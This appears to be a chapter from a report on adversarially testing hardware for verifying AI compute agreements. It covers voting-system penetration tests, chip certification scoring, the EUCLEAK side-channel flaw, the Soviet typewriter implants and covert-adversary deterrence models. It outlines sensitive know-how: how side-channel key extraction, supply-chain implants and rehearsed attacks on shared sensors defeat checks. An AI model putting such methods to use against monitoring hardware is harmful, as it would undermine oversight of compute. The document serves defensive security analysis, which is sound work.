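Federal certification now includes a penetration test, in which testers attack the voting system. The Election Assistance Commission's *NDAA and EAC Penetration Testing Policy* (2026) dates the change to late 2022, when the laboratories gained accreditation under updated requirements that covered penetration testing. Since then the EAC has required a test of every system a manufacturer submits, whether under its older or newer standards. Congress made the test a legal requirement in section 6805 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, and the EAC told election officials in June 2026 that its existing policy already complied.

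The new rule changes the laboratories' task, but section 6805 does not change the arrangement in which the manufacturer pays the laboratory. Manufacturers and laboratories manage the penetration tests between them. Makers of security chips also pay their evaluators. Voting machine manufacturers can also switch laboratories. The Election Assistance Commission's *Voting Systems Under Test* page shows ES&S using one laboratory for two versions of a product and a different laboratory for a third.

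By the IEEE's criteria, the laboratories may be technically independent, but they are not financially independent, and the manufacturers help manage the tests, which limits the laboratories' managerial independence. The EAC's commissioners must vote on which laboratories may do the work. Section 6805 directs them to consider a laboratory's competence but does not mention conflicts of interest.

The SECURE IT Act, the bill behind the new rule, would also have created a pilot programme for independent researchers to examine election systems and report vulnerabilities, but Section 6805 contains only the testing requirement. A state that wants people the manufacturer doesn't pay to attack its machines still has to arrange this itself, as California and Ohio did in 2007.

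## Certified security chips and the scoring of attacks

Makers of security chips pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, as voting machine makers do. But a chip laboratory has to attack the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. Chip certification is the most developed formal system for judging how hard a piece of hardware is to defeat.

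Secure elements are small, simple processors that store secret keys and use them to sign or decrypt data. Bank cards, passports and login tokens contain them. A thief may steal a card, or its owner may want to cheat, so evaluators assume that the attacker has the chip and can take it apart. A seal or network tap that signs its readings must withstand the same attacks, because a prover who extracts the key can sign false readings.

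### Developer, laboratory and certification body

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The European Union applies them through a certification scheme called the EUCC, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out the scheme's rules.

The developer applies for the certificate and writes a security target, which lists the security requirements that the developer claims the product meets. The developer can base these claims on a protection profile, a certified list of requirements for one type of product. It must give the evaluators all the information they need, which can include source code.

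A licensed laboratory then tests the product, looks for vulnerabilities and writes a technical report. The certification body checks that the report matches the evidence and that the laboratory applied the methods correctly. If it has no objection, it issues a certificate, normally valid for at most five years. Developers may not assess their own products.

The developer usually hires and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory is not financially independent by the IEEE's criteria. The certification body limits this conflict of interest in several ways. The laboratory cannot issue the certificate, and it has to justify its ratings in writing to people the developer did not choose. The body can later order a new evaluation, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Laboratories also need accreditation, and authorisation for the more demanding work, which they could lose by being lenient.

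These checks work better on the attacks a laboratory tried than on those it didn't. The certification body reviews the evaluation but does not have to attack the chip itself. A reviewer can spot a rating that the evidence doesn't support, but has more trouble noticing an attack that nobody thought of. The developer may also dispute a rating, and the certification body decides if the dispute isn't resolved. Developers have no reason to dispute ratings that are too generous, so the certification body has to catch those on its own.

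The developer also strongly influences what the certificate means, because the evaluators judge the product against the developer's security target. A certificate may cover only part of a product. A verifier relying on a certificate therefore has to read the target as well as the rating.

### How evaluators score an attack

Evaluators give each attack a score, called its attack potential, that measures the effort it requires. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes the method. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made this version binding for evaluations that began after the regulation took effect in late December 2025.

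Evaluators score finding an attack separately from repeating it. The first score covers developing the attack, showing that it works and writing instructions. For the second, evaluators imagine a different attacker following those instructions on another copy of the chip. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on the chip, because an attack that took experts months to develop may become easy to repeat once someone publishes a script.

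Each factor has several levels, and the points below are in the same order as the levels.

| Factor | Levels | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour, a day, a week or a month; over a month | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8 |
| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert, multiple experts | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 3, 5 |
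| Samples needed | Under 10, 30 or 100; over 100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Equipment | None, standard, specialised, bespoke, multiple bespoke | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |

A proficient attacker can follow existing procedures, while an expert can invent or adapt them. Restricted knowledge is information the developer gives other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical knowledge stays with teams that strictly need it. Each machine or workstation is usually classed as standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that.

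The time score estimates how long the attack would take, which may be longer than the laboratory spent on it. At the highest level, testing a new chip from scratch takes about three person-months, and ENISA considers it unlikely that an evaluator will spend more than three months attacking. If early results are a sound basis for extrapolation, evaluators can award slightly more points for an attack that would take over four months.

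Laboratories can save time with "open samples", chips that run the evaluator's own test software or let the evaluator bypass some protections. They may also get samples whose secret keys they already know. An ordinary attacker would have to steal such samples or obtain them from an insider, so using them adds as many as nine points to the score for finding the attack. The evaluator also estimates what the attack would score without them and normally uses the lower score.

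### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory attacks the signing chip in a new electronic seal. An expert spends six weeks finding a way to extract the key, using confidential documents and ruining most of 20 samples. A technician with the expert's instructions can then extract the key from another seal in three days.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
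| Elapsed time | Six weeks | 5 | Three days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 2 | Only the instructions | 0 |
| Samples | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 16 | | 10 |

The attack scores 16 + 10 = 26. The ratings are as follows:

- 0 to 15: no rating
- 16 to 20: the chip resists attackers with basic attack potential
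- 21 to 24: enhanced-basic
- 25 to 30: moderate
- 31 or more: high

If the laboratory finds no easier attack, the seal's chip resists attackers with moderate potential but not those with high potential. If the developer changes the chip so that finding and repeating the attack both need bespoke equipment, and repeating it takes two weeks, the score gains two points for finding and four for repeating. The total rises to 32, which qualifies the chip as resistant to high attack potential.

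The points for attack time, like the Los Alamos attack times, mean little for a seal in a host's own store. Without the four points for the time needed to repeat the attack, the original chip scores 22 and drops to the enhanced-basic rating.

The scoring also suits verification hardware poorly because it ties the limit on samples to the number of copies the developer expects to make. An attack that needs more samples than the limit counts as impractical, and the chip then automatically gets the high rating. For 20,000 copies, the limit is 1,025 samples to find the attack or 248 to repeat it. By the same formula, the limits for a run of 200 would be 31 and 15. Few ordinary attackers could collect that many samples of a rare device, but a host that had approved the drawings might build its own.

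### What the highest level means

The Common Criteria have five levels of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for smartcard platforms, matches level 4 to moderate attack potential and level 5 to high. At level 5, then, the evaluators conclude that no attack they know of on the chip scores below 31.

Confusingly, the EUCC also has a "high" assurance level, which covers AVA_VAN levels 3, 4 and 5, so a chip can have a "high" certificate without having shown resistance to high attack potential. The label on a certified product has to give both the assurance level and the AVA_VAN level.

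A government might still be able to break a chip certified at level 5. Suppose several experts with one bespoke machine take five weeks to find an attack, and one of them can repeat it in three days with the same machine. For time, expertise and equipment respectively, finding the attack scores 5 + 7 + 5 and repeating it scores 4 + 4 + 6. The total is 31, so a chip that this team can defeat could still earn a level 5 certificate. The scale has no category above "high", so the rating does not distinguish an attack that takes a few specialists five weeks from one that would occupy a national laboratory for years. Even the point totals for the two attacks would differ only slightly, because the scores for time and equipment are capped.

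### The flaw in Infineon's library

NinjaLab, a small security company in Montpellier, France, tests secure elements. In September 2024 it published a flaw in the cryptographic library of Infineon, one of the largest makers of these chips. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. The chips and the faulty part of the library had been through about 80 evaluations at level 4 or 5.

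The flaw affected digital signatures. The chip generates a secret random number for each signature, and the time taken by one step of the calculation depended on this number. The chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed how long that step took. An attacker who worked out the random number could calculate the permanent signing key and make a working copy of, for example, a login token.

Roche put the cost of his measuring equipment at about €10,000, including the computer. He also used an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000 more, but was confident that a cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker needs the device for only a few minutes once its case is open. The later analysis took about 24 hours, but he thought more engineering work could cut that to less than an hour.

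Finding the attack took far longer. The project lasted two years, with long pauses. Roche had neither Infineon's source code nor open samples from the company, so he bought a programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, loaded keys he knew and studied the chip's emissions. He then demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a widely used login token. He found strong signs of the same weakness in two newer Infineon products but did not carry out the full attack on them.

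By a rough calculation with the current table, a chip with this flaw should not have passed at level 5. Finding the attack took more than a month, an expert and specialised equipment, which makes 13 points if he needed fewer than ten samples. Repeating it would take up to a week, a proficient attacker or an expert, and specialised equipment, which makes 10 to 12 points. The total is 23 to 25. The practice card and the length of the project might add three more, but the total would still be below the 31 required for level 5.

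### How Infineon and the certifiers responded

On 19 April 2024, NinjaLab contacted Infineon, two companies that used Infineon's chips, and the German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI. The two agencies, which certify products, later met NinjaLab to discuss the details. According to Roche, Infineon asked for more technical information in early May and reported a working patch on 26 July. It neither confirmed nor denied that all its security chips with the library were vulnerable.

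Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, switched new devices to its own library in May. It could not update the ones it had already sold, and Roche expected the same of most products with the faulty library. According to a news report, heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products with BSI certificates apparently had the flaw and needed recertification, since they met the criteria only with updated software.

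Infineon offered NinjaLab a patched chip, but NinjaLab declined because it could not easily confirm the repair without the source code. It left the task to the licensed laboratories, which have access to the code. They now know what to look for, but they belong to the same system that missed the flaw. Under the EUCC's original rules, as the legal website Lexaris reproduces them, the laboratory that did the previous evaluation also reassesses an unchanged product when new threats appear, and reuses its earlier results where they still apply. This saves money, but the laboratory may repeat its earlier mistakes.

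### Why about 80 evaluations missed it

The laboratories missed the flaw even though the faulty code was within the scope of their evaluations. ENISA's current list of attacks that evaluators must consider includes those that exploit timing and electromagnetic emissions, which were already a familiar threat to smartcards.

Lack of time is a better explanation, though only a partial one. A laboratory cannot do in about three months what NinjaLab did over two years, but it also has less to do, because it could read in the source code the algorithm that NinjaLab spent much of its effort working out. It may matter more that NinjaLab could return to the problem. Roche noticed the odd timing early, but his first attack failed and he closed the project in the summer of 2023. He reopened it in early 2024 and succeeded that spring. A laboratory with the same early results would probably have submitted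 its report by then, perhaps concluding that Infineon's existing protection was strong enough.

That so many evaluations missed the flaw suggests a shared blind spot. If each of 80 independent evaluations had even a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%. So either the chance was much smaller than 5% or the evaluations were far from independent, and both are plausible. The certificates that Roche lists cover only 19 chip models, many of which went through several evaluations.

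Specialists also believed that the algorithm was safe. Roche could find no earlier attack of this kind on it, and he quotes a 2020 paper that describes it as "safe in this context". An evaluator who had read the literature would have had good reason to look elsewhere. Chip makers, laboratories and certification bodies also compile the list of known attacks together. The list gives every laboratory a common minimum to test, but it can also lead them all to look in the same places. ENISA encourages laboratories to look for new attacks, but a laboratory on a fixed budget can more easily justify trying those on the list.

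There is no evidence that a laboratory found the flaw and kept quiet to please Infineon. Money probably had a less direct influence, as with voting machines, because a certificate does not require a two-year search. NinjaLab chose its own target and decided when to stop, which is close to what IEEE means by managerial independence.

The laboratories therefore most likely missed the flaw mainly because they used the same techniques, and limited time made this worse. Paying them from a public fund would not have helped much if they had kept the same methods and deadlines. Access to the design was not enough either, since the laboratories could read the source code and NinjaLab could not. The case supports using testers who have different methods and can keep investigating an odd result after a contract ends.

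Roche mentions two other attacks, ROCA and TPM-Fail, in which independent researchers found flaws in thoroughly evaluated security products. In 2021, NinjaLab also reported a weakness in an older chip from another manufacturer, NXP, that Google had used in its login tokens. That attack needed about ten hours with the device. These cases don't show what proportion of certified chips have serious flaws, because researchers rarely mention the chips they failed to break.

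### Physical attacks on server processors

Some server processors offer attestation, a signed statement about which software they are running, and protect that software's memory even from the machine's operator. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could undermine these guarantees with cheap equipment. The manufacturers replied that such physical attacks were outside their threat model.

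That limit is defensible for ordinary cloud computing. A customer who rents a server mostly fears hackers and other customers, and can expect the cloud company to keep strangers out of the building. The company also risks losing its business if its own staff attack the machines.

In verification, the prover owns the building and can open a server whenever no inspector is present. The manufacturers' security claims exclude the physical attack that the prover is best placed to carry out. Their products may therefore work as promised and still give the verifier no protection against the prover. This is a serious problem for proposals to check AI computing through attestation.

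Smartcard evaluators assume that the attacker holds the chip, so their methods suit this problem better than a server manufacturer's threat model does. But a secure element is small and does very little, while a server processor exchanges huge amounts of data with memory chips elsewhere on the board. Protecting only the processor's signing key would leave those connections exposed. A verifier could lock the whole server in a tamper-indicating enclosure, but then its trust in the attestation would depend on the enclosure and its seals.

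## How state adversaries differ from penetration testers: the Moscow embassy typewriters

In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA) found Soviet implants in electric typewriters from the American embassy in Moscow. The implants had been sending a nearby listening post most of what staff typed. American inspectors could have examined the typewriters at any time, and one inspector had X-rayed parts of some machines in 1978 without finding anything.

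### Sixteen typewriters

In *Learning from the Enemy*, the NSA's published history of the case, Maneki (2012) counts 16 altered machines, 13 in the Moscow embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate. The attack lasted about eight years, but most of the machines were in place for less time. The first went to Moscow in October 1976, and nine of the 13 there arrived in 1982 or 1984.

The NSA began looking for implants after learning in August 1983 that an ally had found one in equipment at one of its own embassies. Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, identifies the ally as France and the equipment as a teleprinter in Moscow. NSA analysts examined the implant and concluded that only a large, modern industry could have made it, so there were probably others.

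In February 1984 President Reagan approved Project GUNMAN, a plan to replace the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment and examine the old equipment in the United States. The ambassador learned of it from a handwritten note that NSA staff delivered in person. He told his employees that they were getting a communications upgrade.

About ten tons of new equipment left for Moscow in May. NSA staff had first X-rayed and dismantled every item so they could check it for changes when it came back. They sealed equipment in bags the Soviet Union could not copy, and the staples in the outer wrapping had microscopic marks. In Moscow, people had to carry most of the equipment by hand because the Soviets had cut the power to the embassy's lift, supposedly for maintenance. The embassy needed 250 typewriters, but the NSA could obtain only 50, so it replaced only those in the most sensitive areas.

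About 25 people searched the returned equipment at Fort Meade, Maryland, six days a week. They inspected each item by eye, then compared X-rays of it with X-rays of unaltered equipment. They started with the cipher machines, where many expected to find the implant, and turned to the typewriters later. On 23 July a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether the circuits in the X-ray were an implant or the typewriter's own memory. The technician said he had been lucky and could easily have missed the coil after so many days of looking at X-rays.

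Six of the 44 typewriters that came back from Moscow had implants. The NSA then trained staff from other agencies to search, and they found ten more. Each implant was inside a metal bar that looked solid. It sensed the movements of the parts that positioned the type ball and sent the readings by radio in short bursts. Engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install one in half an hour.

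### Why earlier inspections missed them

Maneki blames both outdated American methods and Soviet skill. Much of the inspection teams' equipment dated from the 1950s and could not register the implants' short bursts. The Soviets could switch the implants off by remote control when inspectors were nearby. They also hid the signals among television broadcasts and designed the implant to evade a type of detector the Americans used, so they evidently knew how the inspectors worked.

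The technician who examined typewriters in 1978 assumed that any implant would draw on the machine's power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor and the parts that started it. According to Maneki, the implants of that time ran on batteries, although her dates indicate that one typewriter with a mains-powered implant had gone to Moscow in November 1977. The technician may not have examined that one. Choosing typewriters at random would not have helped him, because he was looking in the wrong part of each machine.

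Inspectors also found an antenna in the embassy chimney in 1978, but nobody worked out what it was for. American specialists believed the Soviets eavesdropped only with microphones in rooms, so they had little reason to connect the antenna with office equipment. The Soviet government did not let its own staff type secret documents on electric typewriters.

The case gives some support to independent testing, because the NSA was not responsible for the embassy and had been criticising the State Department's security for years. But the NSA team also had a tip, newer information about Soviet methods, and permission to take the machines away and dismantle them. Any of these may have mattered more than its independence. The history is also the NSA's own account of its success and relies heavily on interviews with its staff, although it reports that many of them were wrong about which equipment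 held the implant.

The State Department created the Bureau of Diplomatic Security in November 1985. In 1988 it built a facility to inspect and pack equipment that handles unencrypted text before sending it abroad. Congress provided $35 million for embassy security in 1986, but the agencies carried out only some of the recommended changes because they cooperated poorly.

The NSA expanded its work on tamper-indicating packaging and began overdue training for the people who used it. In the spring of 1984, an NSA chemist had visited a Navy ship and met the man in charge of its cipher keys. The man praised the plastic bags that the keys' protective canister came in as a good place to keep fish bait. He had also taken all the keys out of the canister at once, which defeated its purpose.

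### What a penetration test leaves out

If the State Department had hired outside testers in 1980 to attack the embassy's communications, they might have tried the locks, the guards and the cipher room. They would probably not have altered a typewriter on its way to Moscow, because the contract would have covered the embassy and the machines were already there.

Maneki thinks Soviet intelligence most likely installed the implants while customs officials had the typewriters. Verification hardware has to make similar journeys. A host that received the inspectors' equipment weeks ahead, as under New START, would have far more than the half-hour needed to install an implant in a typewriter, unless seals or other precautions prevented access.

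An attacker can also tamper with equipment before it leaves the factory. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a study the Pentagon commissioned in 2011 from its advisers on the Defense Science Board, warns that a modern version of the typewriter attack is very feasible. An altered chip inside an ordinary package could behave normally in every test until a particular signal triggered it. The attacker could put it in one chosen system or in a whole batch. The board estimates that fully testing a modern processor or operating system would take years.

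States also prepare for longer than any contract lasts. The Soviets produced five versions of the typewriter implant, improving them over the years. RAND, an American research institute, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that states reuse the tools they build, so one more attack costs them much less than the first. An estimate of the cost of developing an attack from scratch can therefore make a target look safer than it is.

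State adversaries can also use insiders in ways that penetration testers cannot. Maneki found no sign that an American had helped the Soviets, but other operations rely on help from insiders. RAND's list of ways to steal AI models includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired by the target. A hired tester can trick an employee into opening a door but cannot legally blackmail that employee.

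A tester who succeeds tells the client, whereas a state keeps quiet so that it can keep using the attack. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. Public cases therefore cannot show whether a device with no known defeats is secure or whether a state defeated it years ago.

Finally, a state can rehearse its attacks. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two rival governments that check each other's use of AI chips. Either could build a replica of the verification system, practise attacks on it in secret, and then use only those that worked reliably. Penetration testers usually make their mistakes on the real target, where the defenders can notice them.

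| | Penetration test | State attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find weaknesses so that the owner can repair them | Obtain secrets or a false reading |
| Time | Weeks or months | Years, including rehearsal |
| Budget | A fee agreed beforehand | Whatever the target is worth to the government |
| Access | What the owner permits | Anything the state can reach, including factories, shipments and staff |
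| Scope | Listed systems and methods | The device and everyone who makes, carries, installs or reads it |
| Legal limits | The law and the contract | Few in practice, especially on the state's own territory |
| Meaning of success | The testers got in and reported how | The attack worked and nobody noticed |

Ordinary penetration tests are still worth buying. The Defense Science Board reports that the Pentagon's own red teams invariably got into its networks with simple methods, some of them available on the internet. It adds that even the most capable states use the simplest method that works, partly to avoid revealing their best ones. A cheap test can therefore find many of the flaws that a state would try to exploit first. But if the testers find nothing, their client learns very little about the entries in the right-hand column.

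### Scales for ranking attackers

A sponsor can use published scales to specify which attacker a test should represent. These scales rank attackers, whereas the attack-potential scores for security chips rate the effort a particular attack takes. The Defense Science Board divides attackers into six tiers.

| Tier | Attackers | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Amateurs | Run attacks that other people developed |
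| II | More experienced attackers | Write their own tools for publicly known vulnerabilities |
| III | Skilled criminals | Find and use unknown weaknesses, often to steal data for sale |
| IV | Criminal or state teams | Do the same in larger, well-funded and organised groups |
| V | States | Create vulnerabilities in products during design, manufacture or supply |
| VI | States | Combine all this with spies and physical access, in many operations at once |

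The board cites the typewriter implants as an example of an attack from the top of the scale. The most important division for verification hardware is between tiers IV and V. Attackers up to tier IV look for flaws that the builder left by accident, so a careful builder can make their work harder. Attackers from tier V upwards insert flaws themselves. A design review won't reveal a change made to one copy afterwards.

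RAND developed five operational capacity categories to help companies protect the weights of AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Each category includes all the abilities of the ones below it. The lowest categories cover amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The highest covers the top-priority operations of the most capable governments, comparable to 1,000 specialists spending years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion. These specialists would have expertise years ahead of published research and could use access that their government had built up over decades.

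To judge what each category could do, RAND interviewed 32 experts and rated the feasibility of 38 kinds of attack. Eight were probably feasible only for the top two categories. The ratings are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones. This seriously limits how useful the ratings are for designing a treaty, where the strongest attackers are the ones who matter. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the same five levels to 44 ways of stealing research ideas.

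Both scales need adjusting for verification. RAND mostly assumes a foreign government that has to work in secret, and it warns that defence is much harder if a company's own government may act against it at home. A verifier faces something close to this harder case, since its equipment sits on the prover's territory. The prover may also want to falsify what the device reports rather than steal what it stores.

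### How a civilian team could come close

No civilian team will get $1 billion, but a sponsor can give it much of what a state would spend the money to obtain. The team could start with the drawings, the source code and enough devices to practise on. It could keep a device for as long as the host would. Employees of the builder, the shipping company and the inspectorate could agree to act as if they had been bribed, which would show how much damage one dishonest person could do.

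GUNMAN is a reason to extend blind trials from the examiners to the whole supply chain. With the agreement of one or two senior officials, the breakers could alter a few devices in transit to the inspectors. The share of altered devices that went into service would measure how often the chain of custody failed. A trial like this on embassy typewriters in the 1970s might have shown the State Department that its inspectors were looking in the wrong place.

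The team could also start by assuming that a secret attack had already succeeded. The sponsor might tell it to suppose that a signing key had leaked, or that the prover controlled one chip in the device, and ask how far it could get from there. The team would then not need to reproduce methods that only an intelligence service knows.

A team working this way would imitate a state's access better than its ingenuity, because it couldn't discover in a few months what 1,000 specialists might find in several years. Help from a government laboratory would narrow the gap, but that government might be a party to the agreement. The Defense Science Board concluded that no test will ever prove a system secure, and it looked for a measure that could directly predict security but found none.

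### Attackers who cannot afford to be caught

If no test can prove that a device will resist a state, an agreement has to rely partly on the state's fear of discovery. Cryptographers have a model of participants who are deterred in this way. They used to consider mainly dishonest participants who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, and those who may break the rules in any way. Guarding against only the first kind gives weak protection, and guarding against the second is often too slow to be practical.

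Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed a third kind of adversary, which will cheat but wants to avoid being caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats. A protocol that meets their definition may not prevent cheating, but the honest participants will detect any attempt with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor.

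In the basic method, one participant prepares two copies of an encrypted calculation, and the other opens one at random to check it. A cheat who has altered one copy has a 50% chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance rises to 90%. Random selection of warhead detectors works on the same principle.

The probability applies to each attempt to cheat. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a participant who behaves honestly 99% of the time. Even a perfect check can catch this participant in at most 1% of all cases, because it does nothing wrong in the others. For a treaty, the useful figure is likewise the chance of catching a violation when one occurs, which a long record of clean inspections does not establish.

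Cankaya applies the model to an agreement on AI and states it as a rule. Cheating is deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by the cost of being caught, exceeds the expected gain:

p × C > G

Suppose a state would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 50 if caught. If the chance of detection is 0.9, the expected loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45, well above the gain. If the chance is 0.1, the expected loss is only 5, so the state benefits from cheating. Expected loss exceeds the gain once the chance of detection is above 10/50, or 20%, so a verifier could deter this state with a device that misses most violations.

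The result depends heavily on the stakes. If the gain were 60, even certain detection would not deter the state, since it could lose only 50. A government might see its choice this way if it expected a decisive military advantage from a secret AI project or already planned to leave the agreement. Better hardware would then give the other side a valuable warning but would not prevent the violation.

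The penalty a state expects for cheating also depends on whether anyone can show that it cheated. Cankaya notes that a mismatch in the data could come from tampering, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. The verifier can't treat every fault as cheating, because false accusations would destroy the agreement, but it also can't deter cheating if it accepts every excuse. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.3, which makes the expected penalty in the example 15. If the state can pass off half of the detections as malfunctions, the expected penalty falls to 7.5, and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

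*Calling Out Cheaters* deals with part of this problem. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, an honest participant who detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* adds a certificate that the participant can publish to convince a third party, and that a dishonest participant cannot forge to frame an innocent one. In a treaty, such a certificate might establish what a device had sent, but not whether a fault or an engineer was responsible. The two sides would therefore also need evidence of how often the hardware fails without interference. An adversarial test could collect that evidence by running untouched devices beside the ones under attack.

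### Many weak checks

A verifier can make up for weak checks by making many of them. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of catching a violation, regardless of the results of the other checks. The probability that 300 checks all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the verifier catches it about 95% of the time. 23 such checks are enough to reach the 20% chance of detection that deters the state in the example.

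The need to stay hidden favours the defender. As Cankaya puts it, an attacker who does not care about discovery can try as often as it likes, but a covert one loses if it is detected even once. If the system has several layers, an attack has to get past all of them every time.

But checks can easily lose their independence. If all 300 checks use readings from one sensor that the prover controls, they will all receive the same false data, and the chance of detection will be zero however many checks the verifier adds. Similarly, repeating a search in Moscow with the same old equipment added little, because the equipment missed the implants every time and the Soviets could switch them off whenever an inspection team arrived.

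Rehearsal makes a shared sensor more dangerous than it appears from the average chance of detection. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the prover can take secret control of the sensor, and a 95% chance of detecting cheating if it can't. If the prover cheats without knowing whether it has control, the chance of detection is 0.8 × 95%, or about 76%, which looks more than sufficient. But a prover who has practised on a replica may know whether its method works. It can then cheat only if the method works, when the chance of detection is zero.

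Breakers should therefore look for anything the checks share, such as a sensor, a clock, a supplier or a person who reads all the results. Adding sensors from different makers helps only if no single attack can fool them all. Cankaya's design relies on this kind of duplication, along with guards and random inspections, but the paper describes its threat model as under-developed and asks security experts to correct it. The paper presents the design for others to attack, so its claims about how hard it is to cheat still need experimental support.

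### What AI models could change

Cankaya also assumes that rival states will have AI models to help them attack. New tools have made attacks cheaper before. The Defense Science Board reported that ready-made attack kits cost between $40 and $4,000 and let almost anyone exploit known weaknesses that nobody had repaired. An AI model that could find unknown weaknesses cheaply would give a small team an ability that the board placed in tier III or above.

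Such a model might help an attacker find a flaw in the program that runs a seal or a network tap, but someone would still have to obtain the device, alter it and put it back without leaving a trace. It would not have let the Soviets reach the typewriters any sooner, since they already controlled the customs post. We therefore cannot assume that when software flaws become easier to find, hardware becomes easier to defeat by the same amount.

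Civilian breakers could use the same models, which might narrow their disadvantage in skill but not in access. The models would also make old null results less useful. If a team examined a device's software for three months without AI help and found no flaw, a later attacker with a better model might still find one in a few days. The sponsor would have to repeat the test with current tools, even if the builder had not changed the device.

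## Reporting hardware vulnerabilities: the MIFARE and Megamos disputes

A tester who defeats a device has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult, computer scientists who worked together at Radboud University in the Netherlands, faced this decision twice. In 2008 a Dutch court refused a request by the chip maker NXP to stop their group from publishing flaws in an access card. In 2013 an English court granted Volkswagen's request to stop the two from publishing flaws in a car immobiliser.

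### The MIFARE Classic card

MIFARE Classic is a chip used in contactless cards for public transport and building access. London's Oyster card and 2 million Dutch building passes used it, according to SecureIDNews (2008). The chip's security depended partly on a secret encryption algorithm. In December 2007 two German researchers announced that they had reconstructed the algorithm from the chip's circuits, but they withheld some details. A group at Radboud University worked out the algorithm from the way cards and readers responded to faulty messages. On 7 March 2008, the group cloned a card and opened a door at the university.

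According to Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008), the university told the Dutch government on the day it discovered the flaw, because national security might be at stake. Intelligence service experts confirmed the attack on Saturday, and NXP heard about it on Sunday. On Wednesday the interior minister informed parliament, and the university issued a public warning advising organisations to strengthen their other access controls, since nobody knew of a technical remedy. The full algorithm was to appear in a conference paper in October.

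NXP wanted publication delayed until 2010. It also offered to work with the researchers under a non-disclosure agreement, which their leader, Bart Jacobs, refused because it might have stopped him from talking to journalists or members of parliament. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, the university proposed that an arbitrator set the publication date, but NXP declined. NXP went to court in early July.

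### The Megamos immobiliser

An immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the key identifies itself. Megamos Crypto, one of the most widely used designs, also had a secret algorithm. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) write in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* that they studied immobilisers after local police told them about unexplained car thefts.

According to Communications of the ACM, Thales designed the algorithm in the mid-1990s, EM Microelectronic built it into a chip, Delphi put the chip into an immobiliser, and Volkswagen and other companies installed the immobiliser in cars. The researchers told EM in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present their paper in Washington. EM reacted slowly, and Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham by then, so Volkswagen could sue in England.

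Volkswagen asked the authors to publish the paper without the algorithm, and they refused, according to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*. On 25 June the High Court barred them from publishing key sections until a full trial. Verdult gave the August talk without its main technical content. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015) reports that the two sides later agreed the paper could be published without one sentence, which described a component of the chip's calculations.

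| | MIFARE Classic | Megamos Crypto |
|---|---|---|
| First notice to the chip maker | 9 March 2008 | November 2012 |
| Planned publication | October 2008 | August 2013 |
| Court decision | 18 July 2008: publication allowed | 25 June 2013: publication barred |
| Full paper | October 2008 | August 2015, minus one sentence |
| Time from notice to full paper | 7 months | 33 months |

### Why the courts reached different decisions

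EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* reports that the Dutch judge started from the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A party seeking to restrict that right must convincingly demonstrate a pressing social need. The judge found that the university had acted with due care and that the public had a strong interest in knowing about the flaws. The judge also found that any damage would come from the production of a defective chip, for which NXP was responsible, and not from the article.

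In England, Justice Birss recognised the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. The origin of the algorithm also counted against the researchers. They had extracted it from Tango Programmer, a product that cost about €1,000 and was used to make car keys. The judge thought that the product's maker had probably misappropriated a trade secret and that the researchers should have realised this. Examining the chip would have avoided the problem but would have cost about €50,000.

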